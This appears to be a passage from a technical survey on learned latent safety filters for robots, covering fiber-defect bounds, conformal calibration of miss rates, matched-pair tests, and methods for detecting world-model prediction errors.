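Real model errors can be too large for this theorem to be useful. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, trained an encoder for a drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. Their latent model's worst error was 2.46, which left no formal guarantee. They were mainly interested in uncertainty about the drone's state, so their filter checks a set of possible states rather than only the most likely one. The drone passed the gate without a collision in all five runs, compared with one of five when the filter checked only the most likely state and two of five when it added a fixed margin to that check.

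More precise sensors would narrow the set of possible states, but they wouldn't shrink a fiber, because the encoder would still give all its states the same latent. The cars avoided this problem because their encoder preserved the distance between them, the only thing safety depended on. For other encoders, Lutkus and colleagues' rule of rejecting any latent that an unsafe state maps to is sound, but it doesn't measure how many safe states are rejected because a given encoder gives them the same latent as an unsafe one.

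### A perfect model that misses the danger

The two-coordinate system from Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian shows how serious the problem can be when an encoder drops information that safety depends on. The encoder keeps the first coordinate, x₁, and drops the second, x₂. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, and a negative h means harm. The controller does nothing, so x₁ stays at zero while x₂ grows as 0.01·eᵗ. Safety is then 1 − 0.01·eᵗ, which falls below zero after t = ln 100, or about 4.6.

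| Time | Hidden coordinate | True safety | Latent | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.48 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 0 |

The latent model correctly predicts that the latent will stay at zero. If x₂ had started at exactly zero, the latents and actions would have been the same, but the system would have remained safe forever. A monitor that uses only latents and actions therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even with the whole history. Such monitors can detect some prediction errors while a robot is running, but the latent model makes none here.

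This system has no latent certificate, which is a function of the latent that never overstates the true safety. None exists because the hidden coordinate leaves no trace in the latent, it grows without correction, and safety falls without limit as it grows. Removing any one of these conditions would make a certificate possible.

An observer can reconstruct the hidden coordinate, x₂, if it affects the latent. Suppose the first coordinate moves at speed u + c·x₂, where u is the controller's action. Then x₂ = (measured speed − u)/c. If the effect is weak, small measurement errors make the reconstruction inaccurate. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured speed becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

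If the hidden coordinate dies down on its own, it stays within a limited range, and a finite margin can cover the worst case.

If the hidden coordinate x₂ can lower safety by only a limited amount, a cautious certificate is also possible. For example, if the safety function uses 0.5·tanh(x₂) in place of x₂, that term never exceeds 0.5. A filter that keeps x₁ at or below 0.5 then guarantees safety, even though x₂ still grows without showing in the latent.

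This system was designed to show the failure, but a similar one occurs in the cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. Harm here means leaving a track that extends 2 metres to each side, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs with different starting positions and speeds of the cart produced identical latents throughout, but the cart left the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and at the opposite end after 9 seconds in the other.

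For linear systems, under some further conditions, the team shows that a certificate is possible exactly when safety does not depend on any unstable direction that the encoder leaves out. A developer who knows the system's equations can check this condition before training a filter.

### The fiber defect

When a certificate is possible, Mootz and colleagues measure the cost of the lost information with the fiber defect. They pick one reference state x_z in each fiber and define

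D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with latent z

D(z) is the most that true safety can fall below its reference value while the latent stays the same. If the encoder preserves everything that safety depends on, D(z) is zero, as it is for the two cars.

With this second margin, the guarantee for the real system becomes

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Here h is the true safety of the physical state, L is the steepest slope of the latent barrier, γ is the largest error in the latent model's predicted motion, α is the rate at which the barrier may approach zero, and D is the largest fiber defect over all reachable latents. The bound also requires that the barrier never exceed the true safety of the reference states and that the system start where φ is at least −Lγ/α.

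The right-hand side is zero or negative, so the bound alone only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the filter can still enforce it.

A milder version of the two-coordinate system shows how the defect works. Let safety be 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and let x₁ stay at 0.5. The latent barrier, 1 − x₁, is always 0.5. The hidden coordinate, x₂, starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at the rate x₁ − a·x₂, where a is the strength of the damping. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8. If the reference state is x₂ = 0, the fiber defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The latent model is exact, so true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

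If the damping falls to 0.25, the hidden coordinate drifts towards 2 and true safety towards −0.5. The latent barrier stays at 0.5, but the fiber defect rises to 1, which correctly indicates that the guarantee no longer holds.

### Sixty cart-pole encoders

Mootz and colleagues then tested whether these two margins could identify good encoders. They trained 60 small neural networks to compress the cart-pole's four state variables into two numbers, called the latent. All 60 learned to support predictions of how the latent moves and to imitate an expert controller. Half also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent, which the team calls a safety readout. The controllers performed equally well with both kinds of encoder, but the typical error in reading the cart's position from the latent was 14 centimetres for the plain encoders and 0.6 centimetres for those trained with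 the safety readout.

For each encoder, the team estimated the model error and the fiber defect from recorded runs, then checked whether the bound guaranteed safety anywhere. The barrier reaches its maximum of 1 at the centre of the track, so the bound guarantees safety nowhere if the two margins add up to more than 1.

| | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
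| Average margin for model error | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Median fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The fiber defect completely separated the encoders that had useful bounds from those that didn't. Some plain encoders gave almost the same latent to a cart near the middle of the track and one about 1.5 metres away. Model error couldn't be used to tell the two groups apart, because its ranges overlapped heavily and its average was higher for the encoders with useful bounds.

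Model error still affects the size of the guarantee. The counts in the table are for α = 4. With α = 1, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only three of the 30 encoders with a safety readout have a useful bound. None of the plain encoders has a useful bound at any of the four values of α that the team tried.

A useful bound doesn't mean the cart behaved more safely. The controllers kept the cart on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders. The exception was a plain encoder, which the table leaves out. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still 0.26.

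These experiments are also much easier than experiments on a robot with cameras, because the encoders received the true physical state and the team used the same information to estimate the fiber defect. The estimates still came from samples and can be too high or too low, so they can help a developer compare encoders but can't certify one. Recordings from a real robot usually show only whether each action turned out safe, so Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead measure how often safe and unsafe cases overlap in the latent space.

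## How to check a latent constraint against real failures

A robot's recordings usually lack the physical state needed to measure the fiber defect, and the latent model's error did not work as a substitute in the cart-pole experiment by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian. Checking a constraint therefore requires evidence from outside the representation: a failure set that is known exactly, recorded cases with known outcomes, pairs of cases that differ only in the hazard, or trials of the complete system.

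### Comparison with a known failure set

The most complete check compares the constraint's classification of every state with the correct one. This requires the equations of motion and a problem small enough to solve on a grid, like the simulated car of Nakamura and colleagues.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used a similar car to check an uncertainty threshold. Their filter also refuses actions when the world model's uncertainty about the results exceeds this threshold. They trained the world model on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the first figure to 98% but cut the second to 43%. The recorded drives couldn't have revealed that drop, because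 none of them contained a failure.

This check works only for problems with few variables, because a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for the car's three variables and 10¹⁸ for a drone's nine. The check also needs a formula for harm. Agrawal and colleagues could confirm that their calibration produced forbidden regions of the requested size because they had defined harm as a distance between coordinates. A good result on such a problem is evidence that the training method can recover a failure set, but not that a particular classifier recognizes spilled sweets.

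### Held-out cases with known outcomes

For more complicated systems, developers record cases, label how each one turned out, and keep some of them out of training. They then test the constraint on these held-out cases to estimate its miss rate and refusal rate. This method doesn't require equations, but the estimates apply only to cases that arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and any errors in the labels carry over to the estimates.

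Mootz, Amani and Akhavian recorded 3,000 episodes in their maze, each with 60 random actions. An action consists of five short pushes on the ball, and it counts as a hazard if a collision happens before the ball has braked to a stop. Of all the actions, 16.8% were hazards. The team used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. Splitting the data by episode keeps nearly identical moments from appearing in both the training and test sets. The team generated the last 1,000 episodes only after fixing all the models, so those episodes could not influence the choice of models.

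### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration uses held-out hazards to find a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. In the maze, the target miss rate was δ = 2%. A classifier gives more dangerous actions higher scores, and the filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold.

1. Fix the encoder and the classifier.
2. Take one hazard from each calibration episode that contains one, counting only hazards that the ball could still have avoided by braking. This gave n = 598 hazards.
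3. Sort the hazards by score. Those at the low end look safest to the classifier.
4. Compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down. Here 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, so k = 11, and the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

This works because a new hazard added to the sorted list is equally likely to land in any of the 599 places. The filter accepts it only if it lands in one of the lowest 11, so the chance of a miss is 11/599, or 1.84%. With the 12th smallest score as the threshold, the chance would be 12/599, just over 2%.

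The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the old hazards and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Successive moments of one episode resemble each other, so the team took only one hazard per episode. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do the same for drones in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches each flight and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and only the state at that moment enters the calibration.

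Even if the classifier's scores were random, the miss rate would still be below 2%, but the filter would also refuse about 98% of the safe actions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the guarantee always holds and that the score determines whether the result is useful.

The number of hazards limits how low the target can be, because k has to be at least 1. A 2% target requires at least 49 hazards, and a 0.2% target requires at least 499. With the 25 crashes that Feldman and colleagues used in one simulation, the lowest possible target is 1/26, or 3.8%.

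The 1.84% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. A different set of 598 hazards would give a slightly different threshold and a different true miss rate. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for independent cases, that rate lies between about 1.0% and 2.8% for nine calibration sets in ten, and it exceeds 2% for roughly one in three. The rate varies much more when the sets are small. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives an example that translates to 10 calibration hazards and a 10% target, where the true miss rate has an 11% chance of exceeding 20%.

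Finally, the bound covers only whether the filter accepts a hazard, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot stays safe. The two are closely linked in the maze, because the robot brakes when the filter refuses an action, and braking from a recoverable state never causes a contact. A learned backup policy doesn't guarantee this. Seo and colleagues point out that their calibration covers only the filter's detection of unfamiliar predictions, and that errors in the learned safety policy can still lead to failures.

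### The refusals that a latent makes unavoidable

Once calibration has fixed the miss rate, encoders differ mainly in how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian wanted to measure how many of these refusals the latent makes unavoidable. The fiber defect can't measure this when labels only distinguish safe from unsafe, because it jumps to its maximum as soon as one fiber (the set of cases that share a latent) contains both a safe and an unsafe case. Recorded data also never show two cases in the same fiber, since no two camera images produce exactly the same latent.

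The team therefore grouped similar cases into cells. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide the latents into 100 clusters, and sorted the actions into nine bins by their net push. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is one cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Suppose there are three cells. One holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, another holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the last holds 20 safe actions and 19 hazards. Half of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 0.5.

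If a filter makes a single decision for each cell, it can refuse all the recorded hazards only by refusing every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in those cells. It therefore refuses at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells and the amount of data. It would be 0 for any encoder if every case had its own cell, and 1 if all cases shared a single cell. Additional hazards can increase the number of cells that contain a hazard but never reduce it. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells, but it doesn't describe an encoder on its own.

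### Three designs at the same miss rate

The team tried two ways to recover the block. One added labels to the world model's training, and the other used a separate safety encoder. The team compared both with a filter on the unchanged world model's latent, which the planner also uses. All three filters have a 2% target.

| | Planner's latent | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
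|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target miss rate, and the two that exceeded it were within sampling error. At this target, the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. It also refused the fewest at stricter targets. With a 20% target, all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

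The overlap correctly identified the best encoder, but it greatly overstates how many safe actions a trained filter refuses. The classifier takes the latent directly as input, so it can separate a hazard from the safe actions in the same cell, and it is also allowed to miss 2% of hazards. When the team built a filter that makes one decision per cell from the separate encoder, it refused 42% to 44% of the safe test actions.

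The ranking of the other two designs isn't reliable. With 200 clusters, the overlap was about 0.85 for the planner's latent and 0.80 for the jointly trained one, but with 50 clusters the planner's latent was equal or slightly better. Their refusal rates, 30% and 32%, differ by less than the variation between calibration sets. The team trained each of these two encoders only once.

The refusal rate depends on the classifier as well as the latent. The same small classifier refused 16% of the safe actions with the separate encoder, but 26% when it received the full state, which includes the block's position and lacks no information. An encoder can evidently help by putting information in a form that a small classifier can use, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the information is missing.

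### What an average guarantee hides

The filter on the planner's latent met its bound on hazards overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it sorts the scores of all kinds of hazard together. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the problem with a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one satisfies a 90% guarantee.

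In the maze, the filter missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of block hazards, so block hazards can make up at most about 12% of the total. The filter still rejected most of the actions that led to block hazards, presumably because the ball's position and speed made those actions risky wherever the block was. Its latent didn't encode the block, so the filter couldn't respond to the block itself.

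As a remedy, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each group separately, which here means each kind of hazard. The kind of hazard an action will cause isn't known in advance, so a safety filter would have to use the strictest of the resulting thresholds. Each kind also needs its own calibration examples, at least 49 for a 2% target. With fewer, the method in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* would give no usable threshold for that kind, and the filter could meet the target only by refusing every action.

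Separate calibration would reduce the misses on block hazards, but the latent still wouldn't represent the block. The filter would therefore have to refuse more actions whenever a block might be in the way, even when there isn't one. Separate calibration also works only for kinds of harm that someone has thought to label.

### Scenes that differ only in the hazard

Held-out cases can show that the constraint often misses one kind of hazard, but they can't show whether it responds to the hazard itself. A matched pair can show this because the two cases differ only in the hazard.

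To build their pairs, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian placed the ball at many positions near the block, with many speeds and actions. They simulated each combination twice, with the block in a different place each time. They kept a combination only if the action made the ball touch the block in one scene but not the other, and if braking would have worked in both. This gave 1,794 pairs, from which they drew 600 at random.

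A filter distinguishes the two scenes in a pair if it blocks the action in the dangerous scene and allows it in the safe one. The filter on the planner's latent did this for none of the 600 pairs, and its scores for the two scenes never differed by more than 0.00016. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped only a little. The typical distance between the two latents in a pair grew almost a thousandfold, but it was still only about 1% of the distance between hazard scenes from different pairs, compared with 88% for the separate encoder.

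A filter that met its 2% target thus failed every one of these pairs. These results are compatible because the target limits the share of all hazards that the filter accepts, and a filter can meet that limit by rejecting dangerous and harmless scenes alike.

Matched pairs don't show how often a constraint will fail in use. All 600 pairs come from places where the block decides the outcome, and such places may be rare. Matched pairs also require a hazard that someone has already identified and can change without changing anything else. Wang, Wei and colleagues came close to making such pairs in text when they replaced "bomb" with "bread" and kept the rest of the sentence the same.

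Kim and colleagues used a filled bottle and an empty one that looked the same from outside. The camera-only filter hardly distinguished them, stopping almost as many pours from the empty bottle as from the filled one.

### How many trials are enough

Trials of the complete system test the sensors, encoder, predictions, threshold and backup policy together, but there are seldom enough trials to measure a low failure rate.

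If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. So 300 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends the same rule for samples larger than 30. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Zero recorded spills is stronger evidence if someone counted the sweets afterwards than if a camera filmed only the front of the bag.

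Runs that were never dangerous don't test whether the filter catches hazards. If only 30 of 300 runs would have failed without it, zero failures limits its miss rate on dangerous runs to about 10%. The runs also need to be independent, because repeating the same movement from the same starting point 300 times mostly tests one situation.

Seo and colleagues tested safety filters on a robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. They replayed the movements from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse, so every run was dangerous. The tower fell less often with their uncertainty-aware filter than with an ordinary latent safety filter. Replaying failures makes good use of few trials, but it can't measure how often a filter blocks movements needlessly. Once the filter has changed one movement, the later recorded movements may also no longer suit the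 position of the blocks.

The trials by Kim and colleagues were too few to measure rates precisely. The robot lifted the pan of wax in all 20 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate ran from 80% to 100%. The calibrated filters allowed 7 of 50 pours from a filled bottle, so the interval for the miss rate ran from 6% to 27%, which includes both the 12% target and twice that rate. However, 50 trials were enough to show that touch reduced needless refusals, because the intervals for the two filters didn't overlap.

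### What a refusal hides

Once a filter is in use, its decisions limit what anyone can learn about it. Harm that follows an accepted action reveals a miss, but when the filter refuses an action, the robot brakes and nobody sees what the action would have done.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 actions and refuses 100 of them, and three of the 900 accepted actions cause harm. If all 100 refused actions were hazards, the filter caught 100 of 103 hazards, a miss rate of 2.9%, and refused no harmless actions. If none of them were, it missed all three hazards and refused 10% of the harmless actions. The records are the same in both cases, so neither the miss rate nor the rate of needless refusals can be calculated without knowing how many of the refused actions were hazards.

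Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a case at a company that made small loans. The company knew whether approved applicants had repaid, but not whether the applicants its loan officers rejected would have. Its records could therefore be used to test a stricter system, which would reject some of the approved applicants. They couldn't show how well a more lenient system would perform, because it would also lend to people the officers had rejected. The uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. If a new filter accepted 40 of the 100 refused actions in the example above, the outcomes would be unknown for 4% of all actions.

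Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted makes the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as the naive solution, since the old model has already filtered the data. For a safety filter, the only hazards in the data would be the ones it missed, so the next version could stop recognizing the hazards that the old one caught.

In a simulator, researchers can run a refused action anyway to see whether it causes a failure, which is how Mootz, Amani and Akhavian obtained all their labels. On a real robot, they can sometimes set up a case whose outcome they already know. For example, Kim and colleagues knew that every refusal to pour from an empty bottle was unnecessary. Where a failure would do little harm, a developer can also turn off the filter for a while and record what happens. Kim and colleagues did this for 50 pours of rice, but few people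 would accept it for a filter that protects bystanders.

### Random actions and chosen actions

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated their filters on random actions, but a planner chooses actions that bring the ball closer to a goal. The planner also holds each push for five simulator steps, whereas the recorded actions could change direction at every step. The hazards it encounters are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration hazards, so the 2% bound doesn't cover them. The team leaves extending the bound to a planner's actions for future work.

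A change in the mix of hazards alone can push the miss rate above the bound. Suppose the block causes 10% of the hazards in the random data, and a filter misses 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 1.95%, within the target. Now suppose a planner often steers towards a block between the ball and its goal, so that the block causes half of the hazards. The same filter then misses 7.75% of hazards overall.

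Calibrating on the planner's own actions doesn't fully solve this, because the threshold affects which actions the robot carries out and so which situations it meets next. After each change to the threshold, the old calibration data come from a different policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by limiting how much the policy changes. If a change can raise the calibration scores by at most M, adding M to the old safety margin preserves the guarantee. M grows with the largest difference between the two policies, so switching from random pushes to a planner would probably need a margin too large to be useful.

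Another option is to give more weight to the calibration cases that the new policy is more likely to produce. This requires estimating how much more likely each case has become, which is hard when a case consists of hundreds of numbers, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold while the system runs, bounds only a long-run average.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian ran the same planner with each filter in 150 new simulated episodes. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions. The shares for contacts are out of all 150 episodes. The shares for stopping and for reaching the goal are out of the 109 episodes in which the block didn't separate the ball from the goal.

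| Filter | Stopped before the goal | Reached the goal | Touched a wall | Touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state, for reference | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to world model | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and touched the walls or the block far less often. The other two filters stopped it in most episodes. The earlier tests were a good guide to how much each filter would interfere with the planner, since the encoder with the lowest overlap and the fewest needless refusals also interfered least.

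But the ball touched a wall in nine episodes (6%) with this filter, compared with at most two with either of the others (1% and 0%). Block contacts occurred in no more than five episodes with any of the three filters, which is too few to compare.

The extra wall contacts probably happened partly because the ball moved more, since each further action gives the filter another chance to miss a hazard. If a planner proposes ten hazards in an episode and the filter misses each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 18%. Feldman and colleagues avoid this accumulation by calibrating on the moment when each flight failed. Their method bounds the chance that a failing flight of any length ends without an alert, but only for the policy that flew the calibration flights.

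The filter with the separate encoder may also be worse at recognizing the wall hazards that this planner creates. Contacts per episode can't distinguish between the two explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing what share of the planner's hazardous actions each filter refused. A simulator can run every refused action in a copy of the scene to check whether it was hazardous, but a real robot can't.

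## When the world model predicts wrongly

A filter can pass every check on recorded data and still fail when conditions no longer match the recordings. For example, the floor may become slippery or the gripper may wear down, making the world model's predictions wrong even though the encoder, margin function and threshold haven't changed. The filter depends on the world model in two ways, since its value function was trained on the model's predictions and it uses a new prediction to check each proposed action.

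Optimistic errors do the most damage. In the earlier example of a bag that was bound to spill, the best of three movements led to a latent with a value of −0.2. If the world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome, with a value of 0.5, for one of the other two, the state's value rises to 0.5. An overly pessimistic prediction for that movement would leave the state's value at −0.2, because only the best movement counts.

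The false value then spreads to earlier states. A movement that leads into this state looks safe, so the filter allows it and intervenes only when later predictions indicate danger, which may be too late. The safety policy learns the same error and chooses that movement because it looks safe.

Seo and colleagues trained a world model on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain rectangle. When the car's actions would have taken it into the rectangle, the model wrongly predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe.

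The safety margin of Lutkus and colleagues covers model errors up to a known size, but nobody knows in advance how wrong a model will be on a new floor. Researchers have tried to detect these errors by measuring disagreement among several predictors, inconsistencies in the value function, and the gap between predicted and observed latents.

### Avoiding states where predictors disagree

UNISafe, the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks to the world model. Each starts from different random weights and learns to predict the next latent as a probability distribution. The filter measures their disagreement as

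u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is inherently random, every network predicts the same wide distribution and u is close to zero. If the networks predict narrow distributions in different places, their average is much wider than any one of them, and u is large. So u is meant to measure a lack of training data and leave out ordinary randomness.

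UNISafe counts a state as failed if u exceeds a threshold ε, even if the failure classifier finds nothing wrong. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The team then solves the usual Bellman equation with this margin, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot can't get back to familiar situations. If even the safety policy's action has a high u, the robot can stop and wait for a person.

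The team sets ε by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings. In the simulated tasks, this guarantees that at least 95% of new recordings from the same source have at least 95% of their steps below ε. The guarantee limits false alarms but not how often an unfamiliar situation goes unnoticed, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

The benefit is largest when data are scarce. In one experiment, the team trained filters for a simulated car on 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger, plus a varying number of random drives. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy on safe and unsafe states.

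| Random drives | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent filter | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

With 500 or more random drives, the two filters did equally well. In the car test, the area outside the map was safe but unfamiliar, so the team used the car's true position to turn off the penalty there. Otherwise the filter would have penalized the car for escaping the obstacle.

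In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the other two. With a different task policy, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. In the Jenga replays, the tower fell in 8% of runs with UNISafe and 82% with the ordinary filter.

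These reductions are large, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in situations the ensemble classifies as familiar. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so disagreement among its members may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

### Comparing the value function with its own target

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running, without changing the value function. The method, ACoFi, starts from the value Q that the filter assigned to an action. After the robot acts, the next camera image gives a new latent. Putting that latent into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a second estimate, R, which is also the target used to train Q.

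The shortfall is max(Q − R, 0). If an action had a value of 0.5 beforehand and the equation now gives 0.3, the shortfall is 0.2. ACoFi takes a high percentile q of past shortfalls and accepts the next action only if its value is at least

q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z)

When γ is close to 1, this is roughly the normal threshold ε plus q, so an action needs a higher value if recent values were too optimistic.

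In a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed and steering, the learned value fell below the threshold in an average of 2.4 steps per run of about 600 with ACoFi, compared with 3.4 with a fixed threshold. In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the fixed threshold led to 140 unsafe steps per thousand. ACoFi led to between 20 and 54, depending on its settings, and usually reached about as many goals.

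But "unsafe" in these counts means the learned value function gave a low score. Huriot and colleagues don't report collisions with the obstacles, and a crash that the value function scored as safe wouldn't be counted. They call their guarantee soft because it bounds a long-run error rate in terms of this learned value and doesn't certify that the safety policy is safe.

### Measuring the error directly

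In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal measure prediction error as the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder produces from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around the next predicted latent, with a radius based on past errors, and searches that ball for the latent with the lowest safety value. If the predicted latent has a value of 0.4 but the lowest value in the ball is −0.1, the filter uses −0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

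The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose source changes over time, such as stock prices. ACoFi uses the same method to choose its percentile. Ordinary conformal calibration chooses one percentile and keeps it, while the adaptive version changes it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

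Here α is the share of steps on which the designer allows the error to exceed the radius. The term errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. The next radius is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of all past errors, with a small correction for how many there are.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If there are 99 past errors of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and αₜ is 0.2, then the radius is 0.80.

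1. The robot reaches a slippery patch and the error is 1.5, which is outside the radius. The new αₜ is 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, and the radius grows to 0.85.
2. The next error is 0.7, which is inside. The new αₜ is 0.16 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.17, and the radius shrinks to 0.84.

One miss therefore raises the radius as much as four steps without a miss lower it, which keeps the long-run miss rate at one in five. If the error had stayed at 1.5, the radius would have reached 1.5 after four steps. A larger λ would make the radius adjust faster, but Gibbs and Candès warn that it also makes the results less stable.

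Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT) when the process starts at α. With these settings the bound is 17/T. It holds however the world changes, but it is loose for short runs. After 100 steps, which take under seven seconds on Cao and Bansal's robot, the miss rate could still be 37%. Misses can also cluster without violating the bound, most likely just after the world changes, when the radius is still too small.

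A very large ball would include vectors that correspond to no real scene, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius using calibration recordings. The filter starts with the radius at the cap and can shrink the ball as errors accumulate. The cap weakens the guarantee further. With the real robot's settings, the error may exceed the radius on up to 45% of steps, plus the 17/T term, and this bound holds with only 75% probability. The guarantee is about distances between latents, so it doesn't directly limit the rate of harm.

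### A car that moves too fast

To compare the signals, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone around the obstacle. Inside the zone, the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training, so each step brings it closer to the obstacle than the model predicts.

The cars using an ordinary latent filter, UNISafe or ACoFi all hit the obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision, and a map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The networks in the ensemble made nearly the same wrong prediction.

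ACoFi's shortfall was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, although the car was heading for a crash. The value function had been trained on the same incorrect world model, and the value it assigned to each new latent was at least as high as the value it had predicted.

The measured prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. This enlarged the ball and lowered the lowest value inside it, so the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal designed this case to isolate the problem, so it shows that the other two signals can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

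### When to trust an ensemble

All the networks in an ensemble learn from the same recordings. Where recordings are sparse, different starting weights lead the networks to different guesses, so their disagreement is informative. But if the car always drives at one speed in the recordings, every network learns that speed.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured this in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on DINOv2 latents and changed the physics partway through a run. The table shows how much each quantity changed compared with an identical run without the change. The figures for the shove are from the moment it happened.

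| Change | Error in physical position | Measured latent error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell while the predictions got much worse. A threshold that falsely flags 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

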